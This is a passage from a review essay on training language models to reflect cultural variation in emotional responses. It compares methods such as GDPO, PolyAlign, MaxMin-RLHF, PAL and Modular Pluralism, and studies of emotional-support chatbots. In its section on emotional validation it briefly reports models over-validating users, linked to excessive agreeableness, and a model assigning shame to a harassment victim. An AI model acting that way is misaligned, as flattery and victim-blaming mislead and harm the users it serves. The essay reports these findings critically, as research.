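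The results have two weaknesses. The researchers split the data by dialogue, and each survey question had produced many dialogues, so the models may have seen some test questions in training with different wording. The written replies also often failed to express the opinion the model had just chosen. According to GPT-4o, only 57% to 59% of Pythia's replies did. If a model chose "guilt" a fifth of the time but often went on to write something else, its replies wouldn't have the right distribution.

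GDPO also did better than SFT and DPO on Amazon film reviews, where the belief was a rating from 1 to 5 and the reply was the review. Film ratings are closer to emotion than opinions about the European Union are, but they only show how much someone liked a film, not whether it made them sad or afraid.

GDPO preserves variation within a group but needs a separate model for each group, so capturing differences between countries requires training one model per country. It also needs data that record each person's belief. Most preference datasets record only which reply a rater chose, so, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge, researchers would have to infer the beliefs.

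### Balancing many kinds of conversation

*PolyAlign* starts from a different problem, that training data contain far more of some kinds of conversation than others. Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *PolyAlign*, divide human responses into "buckets" by language, length, type of response, and whether the conversation has one turn or several. Their first step, Bucket-SFT, gives each example the weight

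w = N / (B × n)

where N is the number of examples, B the number of buckets and n the number of examples in that bucket. Suppose a developer used countries as buckets and had 9,000 answers from Americans and 1,000 from Zambians. Each American answer would get a weight of 0.56 and each Zambian answer a weight of 5, so both countries would count equally. This would protect Zambians' typical feelings from being swamped, and if the data included every Zambian's answer, also the variety among them.

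The second step, human-distribution preference optimisation (HDPO), adds a penalty to DPO:

loss = DPO loss + λ [p s(A) + (1 − p) s(B)]

A is the preferred reply, B is the rejected reply, p reflects how strongly the model favours A, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The score s estimates how far a reply lies outside the normal range for its bucket. By default, the normal range for a text feature runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile of human responses.

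Despite its name, HDPO doesn't train the model to reproduce a distribution. A model that wrote the same typical reply every time would stay inside the range and incur no penalty. If one of the features were how angry a reply sounds, the penalty would discourage both the angriest and the calmest tenth of human reactions.

Teja and colleagues tested both steps on four small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, in English and Chinese. One of their measures, G-MAUVE, compares the distribution of a model's texts with that of human texts, and a higher score is better. The averages across the four models are:

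| | SFT | Bucket-SFT | DPO | HDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Chinese | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.79 |

HDPO scored lower than Bucket-SFT for every model in both languages. In Chinese it avoided much of the drop in score that DPO caused, but on average it didn't in English. By this measure, preference learning made the models' texts less like the range of human texts, even with a penalty designed to prevent that.

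In English, human raters nonetheless gave HDPO's answers an average of 4.81 for usefulness and naturalness, compared with 4.72 for Bucket-SFT and 3.30 for DPO. They could also identify which kind of conversation an answer belonged to 82% of the time with HDPO and 64% with ordinary SFT. These results are compatible with HDPO's answers resembling one another, because people who judge answers one at a time can't see the resemblance. HDPO preserved the differences between buckets well, but the evidence that it preserves the variety within them is weak.

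The buckets don't distinguish countries, and most of the data are questions with factual answers. Language is the only feature that approximates culture, and it would put Nigerians, Indians and Americans who write in English in the same bucket.

### Protecting the group that a model serves worst

A developer could also accept that one model can't match everybody and try to make sure that nobody does too badly. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, learn a separate reward model for each group and then train the language model to maximise

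min over groups u of (average reward for group u) − β × KL divergence from the reference model

At each step, training improves the model for whichever group currently gets the lowest reward.

In the earlier two-country example, always giving the reply that validates the user's anger pleases 80% of people in country X and 30% in country Y. Leaving the KL penalty aside, the max-min rule would have the model give that reply half the time, which pleases 50% in each country. This is fairer to Y, but the even split doesn't match the preferences of either country. Wu and Bodhwani likewise say that helping the worst-served group is a legitimate goal but may not preserve how common each preference is. The rule is also unnecessary when the model knows the user's country, since it could then please 80% in X and 70% in Y.

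Comparing groups also requires a common scale for their rewards. The Bradley–Terry formula determines only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score for one country makes that country look better served without changing the choices the formula predicts.

The method doesn't require group labels for raters, but it needs several choices from each rater. It assigns each person to the reward model that best explains their choices, retrains each model on the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeats. With simulated raters, this sorted everyone correctly after four rounds.

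Chakraborty and colleagues tested a single reward model with the same simulated raters, played by GPT-4. The model predicted one group's choices 70% of the time when the two groups were the same size, but only 42% of the time, worse than guessing, when the other group was ten times as large. They then trained Tulu 2 7B, an open model, and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the original. For one pair of groups, the max-min model won 57.5% of comparisons by the majority's standards and 60% by the minority's, while the model trained on the ten-to-one data won 55% and 45%. The test had only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little.

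Another experiment used GPT-2 to write film reviews. Most of the simulated raters wanted a positive tone, and the rest wanted short reviews. Ordinary training produced positive but long reviews, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy test because the two preferences are compatible. A single reply cannot, by contrast, combine telling a user to stand their ground with telling them to apologise first.

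*MPO* (2025) points out that balancing competing goals in the max-min approach makes training unstable, and that training several reward models and running reinforcement learning on them takes a lot of computation. The paper proposes combining preferences after training instead.

### Placing each person among several types

Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, also learn from raters who disagree, but they don't put each person in a single group. They represent replies as points in a space and give each person an ideal point. Someone is more likely to prefer reply A to reply B the closer A is to their ideal point:

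probability of preferring A = h(d(B, a)² − d(A, a)²)

Here a is the person's ideal point, d is distance, and h is a function that rises from below one half to above it as its input passes zero. Each ideal point is a weighted average of a few prototypes that everyone shares:

a = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_K p_K

The weights are never negative and add up to 1. One prototype might represent people who want a chatbot to take their side after a quarrel, and another might represent people who want help making peace. A user could be 70% the first and 30% the second. To add a new person, the system only has to learn their weights, which takes far fewer comparisons than learning a new reward model.

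This approach fits what psychologists know about culture better than one reward model per country does. A country would be a group of people with different weights rather than a single point, and the groups for two countries could overlap, as the ratings of American and Japanese students do. PAL could therefore represent variation both between and within countries, though Chen, Rege and colleagues haven't tested it on countries.

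PAL worked very well when the researchers created the disagreement. They added colour filters to pictures so that simulated groups would prefer different colours, and PAL predicted 95.2% of choices, compared with 75.4% for a single reward model. On real people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, extra prototypes made almost no difference. Accuracy on people in the training data was 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten.

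Chen, Rege and colleagues blame the data, because companies often give raters strict criteria and check that they follow them, which removes personal taste. In one large set of pictures, raters who judged the same pair disagreed only 701 times in 12,487. Another possibility is that people don't differ much in which summaries they prefer. Either way, data with little disagreement is a poor test of a method for learning disagreement, and emotional advice would be a much better one.

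PAL is a reward model, so it predicts who likes which reply but does not determine what the language model should say. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) discusses it alongside distributional preference learning, which gives each reply a range of possible scores instead of a single one. A reply that divides raters would have a wide range, which could help developers notice that its average score is misleading. Neither method settles what aligning a model to "the people" means if their preferences differ, a question the paper also raises.

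### Combining models of different communities

The methods so far change a model's training data or its objective. Feng, Sorensen and colleagues leave the main model unchanged in *Modular Pluralism* (2024) and add smaller ones around it, each fine-tuned on the writing of one community. Each community model comments on the user's question. The main model then uses the comments according to the aim: it summarises them for Overton pluralism, picks the most fitting one for steerable pluralism, or combines distributions for distributional pluralism. In the last case, it answers the question once with each comment in view, which gives a distribution d for each community, and takes a weighted average:

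d = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_k d_k

The method can produce variation within a country even when the answers for each community never vary. If one community's comment always leads the main model to answer "anger" and another's always leads it to answer "guilt", the average contains both. Each community's weight should be its share of the population, but these shares are rarely available. With equal weights, the result depends on how someone divided the population into communities. In this example, half the answers would be "anger", but splitting the first community in two would raise this to two-thirds without any change in how people feel.

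Feng and colleagues compared the results with survey answers from several countries. For ChatGPT, the average Jensen–Shannon distance from those answers fell from 0.44 to 0.32. Across their tests, the improvement was largest for the United States and smallest for Nigeria, probably because the six community models had learned from mostly American news and Reddit posts. For the pretrained version of Llama 2 13B, the distance from Nigerian answers rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.30. Adding a model trained on descriptions of African culture reduced the distance for Nigeria and Kenya by an average of 6.7%, and adding one for Asian culture reduced it for Japan and India by 5.2%.

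A developer can add a missing culture without retraining the main model or collecting survey answers. But one model for all of Africa is as crude as the regional groups in the ISEAR experiment. Jo also objects that the method assumes each community model represents its community well, which is hard to check. Public posts are also an unreliable guide to what people feel.

When the aim was to show several perspectives, human judges preferred replies that summarised community models' comments to those from a model simply told to be diverse, which tended to give a rigid "on one hand, on the other" answer. However, the final replies included only about half of the comments. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, have since trained a single small model to give several perspectives itself, without community models or a separate model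 to summarise their comments.

### What an emotional version would need

None of these experiments measured how people from different countries feel about an event. The film-review experiment used simulated raters' preference for a positive tone, not emotions that people reported. The closest tests on emotion are by Bhattacharyya and colleagues, who changed the temperature rather than training the model, and *ArtECulture*, which fine-tuned on majority labels. So it isn't known whether any of the methods would make a model's emotional answers as varied as people's.

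Such a test needs many people from each culture to respond to the same events, but existing datasets with more events tend to have fewer people responding to each. The survey by Salvador and colleagues has about 200 people per group, but only four situations. CEDAR, the benchmark by Dai and colleagues, has 1,166 text stories, but often only five speakers per language for each story. In ISEAR, each student described a different event.

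A few people per event may be enough for training, because their individual quirks average out over thousands of events, as long as the data keep every answer. Testing requires more people per event. If half of a population would feel angry, the share of angry people in a sample of five will typically be off by about 22 percentage points, so even a perfect model would seem wrong. With 200 people, the typical error is 3.5 points. Collecting 200 answers to each of 500 events in each of ten countries would require 20,000 people if each person judged 50 events. That is a large survey, but much smaller than the one behind PLURAL.

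Some countries might need less data. *Group Preference Optimization* (2023), an early method, trains a model on groups with plenty of data so that it can predict a new group's preferences from a few examples. Yao and colleagues note that its tests covered only multiple-choice questions.

A model trained only on stories like CEDAR's, which were meant to draw different responses from speakers of different languages, could learn that cultures always differ. Wu and Bodhwani recommend including questions that different groups answer alike, since a model that invents differences there is spreading stereotypes.

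Participants should also be able to report more than one emotion, because many feelings are blends, and researchers then have to record which emotions each person reports together. For example, after a quarrel, half the people in one country might feel both angry and guilty and the other half neither, while in another country half might feel only angry and half only guilty. In both countries, 50% of people feel angry and 50% feel guilty, so a model trained to match those percentages separately would treat the two countries as identical.

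Finally, a model can have a small error for each country and still lose the difference between them. If 60% of people in one country and 40% in another would feel angry, a model that predicts 50% for both is wrong by only 10 points for each country, but it erases the difference. If it predicted 80% and 20%, it would triple the difference with errors of just 20 points. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) have developed a measure of how well a model keeps such differences, which Wu and Bodhwani describe as a check for both flattening (the first mistake) and caricature (the second).

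## How a model should respond to one person's feelings

A model that matches a population's range of feelings can still give one person an unsuitable reply. Conversely, Wu and Bodhwani point out that a model that predicts individual users well may still miss much of the population.

Whether a user's nationality allows a good first guess about their emotional response depends on how closely people resemble their country's average.

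### How much nationality reveals

Research on immigrants' emotional patterns also shows how loosely most people fit a national average. In *Where Do My Emotions Belong?*, De Leersnyder, Mesquita and Kim (2011) surveyed 47 people of Korean origin and 44 European Americans in California, and 144 people of Turkish origin and 83 other Belgians in Belgium. Participants described a recent event of a given kind, such as an occasion at home when they felt good about themselves, and rated how strongly they had felt each of 20 emotions. The researchers dropped three emotions whose meaning seemed to differ between groups, then correlated each person's remaining ratings with the majority's average ratings. A correlation of 1 means a person's ratings rise and fall from one emotion to the next exactly as the majority's do.

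*Feeling right is feeling good* compares whole patterns of emotion because the strongest emotion alone can hide a difference. In its example, two students receive applause and both feel mainly pride, but the Belgian student also feels embarrassed and the European American student does not.

| Group | Average correlation with the majority's pattern |
|---|---|
| European Americans | 0.64 |
| Korean immigrants in the United States | 0.50 |
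| Korean Americans born in the United States | 0.70 |
| Belgians | 0.61 |
| Turkish immigrants in Belgium | 0.53 |
| People of Turkish origin born in Belgium | 0.57 |

Immigrants fit the majority's pattern less well than the majority did, as the researchers expected. (The 0.70 comes from only about 13 people and doesn't differ significantly from the European Americans' 0.64.) But European Americans didn't fit it closely either. Squaring 0.64 gives about 0.41, so the group's average explains roughly two-fifths of how a typical member's ratings vary from one emotion to another. Some of that two-fifths must reflect what people everywhere share, such as feeling more pride than boredom after a success.

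The fit was much weaker in unpleasant situations. Across all groups, the average correlation was 0.39 in the American study and 0.32 in the Belgian one, which corresponds to only 10% to 15% of the variation. People mostly seek emotional support about unpleasant situations, so a national average is least informative where it would be most useful to a chatbot. These figures somewhat understate how informative an average can be, because each participant described a different event. A model with data on how a country's people typically react to the user's exact situation could do better.

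A user's stated cultural identity may not help a model much in understanding their emotions. Neither study found that a positive attitude towards the host country's values and customs predicted a closer emotional fit. De Leersnyder and colleagues suggest that a woman born in Belgium might identify strongly as Turkish even though her emotions have become more like those of other Belgians. If she tells a chatbot that she is Turkish, that reveals more about how she sees herself than about how she reacts to a quarrel.

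The 2011 studies compared people with more and less exposure to the host culture, so they couldn't show anyone's emotions changing. *Emotional Acculturation* (Kim and Mesquita, 2025) describes a later study that followed more than 5,000 pupils in Belgian schools for three years. Minority pupils who had more contact with the majority fitted its emotional patterns better one and two years later, and a better fit also predicted more contact. On average, families take two to three generations to become emotionally indistinguishable from the majority, but people of the same origin, generation and place of residence still differ greatly.

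One person can also have more than one emotional pattern. Kim and Mesquita report that Turkish Belgians fit the Belgian pattern better at work and the Turkish one better at home. In a diary study, pupils of Turkish origin fitted the majority's pattern better when the conversation was in Dutch. A single label for these users' culture leaves out the useful information, which is where the quarrel took place and with whom.

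A model might try to infer a user's background from their writing. Şencan, Mesquita and Hoemann (2025), in *Cultural fit in emotion versus language*, asked Dutch-speaking Belgians and Turkish migrants to describe emotional situations and rate their feelings. The words people used distinguished the two groups better than the ratings did, and the two measures of cultural fit didn't agree. A model could therefore correctly recognise from someone's wording that they come from Turkey, but wrongly assume that they feel what people there typically feel.

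### Systems for emotional support

Several groups have built systems that aim to give suitable emotional support in more than one culture or outside English. *I Understand How You Feel* (Pang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied emotional validation, or telling someone that their feelings make sense. Validation can calm people, but a chatbot that validates every message soon sounds hollow, so the researchers trained a small system, MEGUMI, to decide when a reply should validate. It combines a general multilingual language model with two models trained to recognise emotion, one in English and one in Japanese.

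The training data came from about 120,000 English and Japanese messages and replies. People labelled about 6% of the replies as validating or not, and a classifier labelled the rest. The systems then predicted from the conversation so far whether the next reply would be validating. In the table, precision is how often a system was correct when it decided to validate, and recall is the share of suitable moments it found.

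| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 36% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions only | 38% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 36% | 91% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, with three examples | 40% | 87% |
| MEGUMI | 51% | 66% |

Llama validated so often that its precision was barely better than chance, and fine-tuning it on the same task didn't help. Pang and colleagues connect this over-validation with the excessive agreeableness that other researchers have found in aligned models. MEGUMI was more selective, but it missed a third of the suitable moments. Nobody could do this task perfectly, because people disagree about when validation is appropriate. On average, three native speakers per language agreed with the labels only 72% of the time.

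Native speakers also rated 100 replies without knowing who or what had written them. Replies written by people scored 5.92 for emotional understanding, against 5.59 for GPT-4.1 nano and 5.35 for Llama. The only evidence that GPT-4.1 nano improved further when told to reason step by step is another language model's scores. Some of the Japanese conversations are machine translations of English ones, so the data are weak evidence of whether Japanese and English speakers want validation at different moments.

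In *Guiding Language Models to Be More Empathetic*, Faria, Moin and colleagues (2026) changed only the prompt. They collected 625 descriptions of personal problems in Bangla from Facebook groups, a television programme and a student questionnaire. Two clinical psychologists in Bangladesh answered about 30% of them, and three language models answered the rest. The full prompt gave the model the role of a compassionate adviser, examples of the psychologists' answers, and instructions to reflect on the user's emotional state and circumstances before replying. xAI's model Grok 4 then scored the replies from 1 to 5. The table shows the scores for cultural appropriateness.

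| | Plain prompt | With examples | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.9 |

The psychologists' own answers scored 4.6, but they answered different cases, so the comparison with the models is rough. About half of each model's improvement came from the examples alone. No model received further training, so the models could evidently already write more suitable replies than they gave by default. Cultural appropriateness was still the weakest of the four qualities Grok scored, behind empathy, clarity and ethical soundness.

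The psychologists also rated the models' replies without seeing Grok's scores. Their agreement with Grok was 0.71 overall, where 1 is perfect, but fell to 0.59 for sexual abuse and 0.57 for self-destructive thoughts. The automatic scores are therefore least reliable on the topics where a bad reply would do the most damage. The people who had described their problems never judged the replies.

Culture can also enter the training objective itself. Pussadeniya, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2025), in *Affective-CARA*, use reinforcement learning with the reward

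R = α R(cultural) + β R(emotional) + γ R(feedback)

The cultural part measures how similar a reply is to what a database lists as appropriate for the user's culture. The emotional part measures whether the reply's tone follows the expected course. The last part is feedback from users, and α, β and γ are weights. The researchers built the database on StereoKG, a collection of 4,722 stereotypes about five nationalities and five religious groups. They added ratings of valence and arousal, and checks meant to reduce bias.

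Human raters gave the system's replies 4.82 out of 5 for emotional appropriateness, compared with 3.12 for Qwen2.5-Omni, a general model from Alibaba. When the researchers replaced their training method with standard RLHF, the score fell to 4.12. They describe this difference as a 39% gain, but 4.82 is only 17% higher than 4.12. Removing the valence and arousal ratings from the database lowered the score further, to 3.74, so much of the benefit seems to come from the information the system looks up rather than the training method.

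The paper also reports a 61% reduction in cultural bias, measured by how far cultures are from being represented equally often. A system that repeated one stereotype about every group equally often would get a perfect score, so the reduction doesn't show that the replies treat users as individuals.

### What the place expects and what the person wants

To respond well, a model has to distinguish a culture's expectations from the user's wishes. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) tested how models choose when the two conflict. The test covers etiquette and social decisions, not feelings. In one scenario, an Indian guest in Finland must decide how to enter a host's sauna, where the custom is to go in without a swimsuit or towel. The model chooses either the custom or the guest's preference.

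Of the six models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-5.4-mini allowed personal preferences most often, while Mistral 7B almost always followed the custom, even when the guest and the host both preferred to ignore it. On average, the models followed custom more often in Asian and Middle Eastern settings than in Western and Latin American ones. They also gave people less freedom in their own country than they gave foreigners. A user who disagrees with the customs of the place where they grew up would therefore get the least support from these models.

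Borah and colleagues also compared models before and after instruction training. Llama became much more likely to allow personal preferences and Qwen slightly more likely, while DeepSeek and Mistral moved towards custom. Alignment training therefore does not affect this choice the same way in every model. The effect may depend on whether a developer's examples reward respect for others or support for the user's own decisions.

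The researchers then asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States what they would do in such situations and what would be socially appropriate. People in Brazil and India were somewhat more willing to follow a preference themselves than to call it appropriate, while the reverse was true in the United States and South Africa. Participants agreed least about scenarios set in their own country, perhaps because they knew the exceptions. A model that presents a custom as settled may therefore be describing a country as outsiders see it.

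Models were poor at recognising which situations divide people. The best correlation between a model's variation and people's was 0.24, for GPT-5.4-mini. Giving models the participants' country, age and gender brought two models closer to people's rates of following custom, but made others slightly worse or left them unchanged. The forced choice between two actions excluded compromise and explanation, which a good adviser would often use.

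### What to assume when the user has said little

Pussadeniya and colleagues want a chatbot to respond differently to a sad user from Tokyo and a sad user from New York. The best reason to adapt to the user's country is that local expectations have consequences. Kim and Mesquita report that people whose emotions fit the typical pattern of their own culture tend to have better relationships and higher well-being. Advice that ignores how a family will react could leave the user worse off. But this isn't a reason to steer people towards the typical feeling, because Kim and Mesquita also cite studies in which fitting the majority's pattern harmed minorities in situations where the typical response was itself unhelpful.

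Critics object that using averages in this way is stereotyping. Borah and colleagues warn that a model may reinforce stereotypes and pressure to conform if it gives too much weight to cultural norms. Wu and Bodhwani think demographic labels are most defensible when used to define a population and check how a model treats it, not to assume that everyone in a group has the same view. By that standard, a developer could use Japanese survey data to test whether a chatbot systematically misreads Japanese users, but the chatbot shouldn't assume that any particular Japanese user feels embarrassed.

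A more cautious policy is to adapt only to what the user says, which works well once the user has said a little. For example, suppose that after a quarrel with their mother, 60% of people in country A feel mainly angry and 40% mainly guilty, and that these figures are reversed in country B. Suppose also that a user who mentions such a quarrel adds that they keep thinking about what they said to their mother, and that guilty people write this four times as often as angry people.

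| Chance that the user feels mainly guilty | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing only the country | 40% | 60% |
| After one such remark | 73% | 86% |
| After a second, equally telling remark | 91% | 96% |

The difference between the countries shrinks from 20 percentage points to 5. After two such remarks, a model should no longer rely on nationality, because the remarks are better evidence.

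The weakness of this policy is in the first row. A model that ignores the user's country isn't neutral, because it still has to start from some assumption. If most of its training text comes from country A, it will start from A's figures for everyone, including users in B. Agarwal and colleagues similarly argue that current models disproportionately reflect Western values and that this harms users elsewhere, for instance by making the values those users express in writing more alike. They add that models built for a particular region are often "fluent but foreign", with good command of the local language but American values. Steerable models, which can follow a specified perspective, don't solve this by themselves, because few people specify one when they write about a painful quarrel.

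Both objections are sound, but they apply at different points in a conversation. A country's figures are most useful before the user has said much, and even then they are more a reason to keep a possibility in mind than to state it. For a user in B, the model should be ready to respond if the user mentions guilt, but it should not open with "you must feel guilty", which would be wrong for 40% of people there.

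Often the simplest solution is to ask the user what they feel. In the example, guessing the more common feeling in the user's country is right 60% of the time, while a frank answer to one question would tell the model which feeling the user has. The model can also ask what help the user wants, since two people with the same feeling may want different replies. Faria and colleagues asked students in a questionnaire whether they preferred someone to listen, practical advice, encouragement or professional support.

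Asking also has drawbacks. A person in acute distress may have no patience for questions, and someone in danger needs help immediately. Where people rarely admit to anger at their parents, a user who is asked directly may give the acceptable answer instead of the true one. Questions are most worthwhile when the answer would change the advice, as when the model asks whether the user wants to repair the relationship or get some distance from it.

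The model could instead offer several readings of the user's feelings in one reply, as in Overton pluralism. This suits mixed feelings and lets users recognise what they feel without having to describe it themselves. It also avoids attributing one emotion to a nationality. But a long list sounds generic, and someone who has already said they feel guilty may feel ignored. The readings also depend on the model's training, so it will leave out a reaction common in the user's country if it never learned it.

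### When a local norm harms the user

Adapting to a culture is harder to defend when its norms work against the person asking for help. Faria and colleagues collected the case of a student in Bangladesh who was walking home in a saree when a man insulted her and touched her waist. She ran away, too ashamed to speak. She wrote that society often blames women for such attacks and asks why they dressed that way. A reply that followed this norm would advise her to dress differently, much as Gemma2 assigned shame to a Chinese person harassed by an employer.

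Scoring systems don't automatically prevent such replies. Faria and colleagues score ethical soundness separately from cultural appropriateness, but they accept a reply if its four scores average at least 4. A reply that scored 1 for ethics, the lowest possible, and 5 on the other three would average 4 and pass. In their study, the psychologists reviewed accepted replies and could catch this, but a chatbot trained on the average alone would not have that check. The reward in *Affective-CARA* has no separate term for harm, so it relies on the database and users' feedback to discourage a cruel but culturally typical reply.

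Agarwal and colleagues focus on representation. They hold that people's views of what one ought to do are most directly relevant to what an AI should recommend, and that cultural alignment concerns a population's tendencies, which individuals may not share. They don't argue for one way of building culturally aligned models. Representation is a good reason to stop treating Western values as the default, but it doesn't by itself justify excluding a country's majority view of women's roles from a model's advice.

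Developers could set limits that apply everywhere, such as never blaming the victim of an assault. The objection that companies in a few rich countries would be imposing their own culture's norms as universal ones is weak in this case, because the student is Bangladeshi too and rejects the blame. Treating the blame as "the culture" would mean siding with some Bangladeshis against others. The objection is stronger for matters such as duty to parents, where the user may share the norm and want help living up to it.

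Knowing about a norm is useful even when the model shouldn't endorse it. In one scenario by Borah and colleagues, an American woman visiting a home in Afghanistan would rather not cover her hair before going out with the family. A good adviser would tell her what her hosts expect and what could happen to her or to them if she doesn't, then let her decide. Similarly, the model could acknowledge to the student that people around her may blame her, which affects whom she can safely tell, and say clearly that the man was at fault.

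Suppose she had instead written that she was ashamed because she had dressed badly. A model that adapted only to what she said might agree with her. Emotional validation, as Pang and colleagues define it, doesn't require agreement, so the model can say that shame is an understandable reaction to being humiliated in public without accepting that she did anything shameful.
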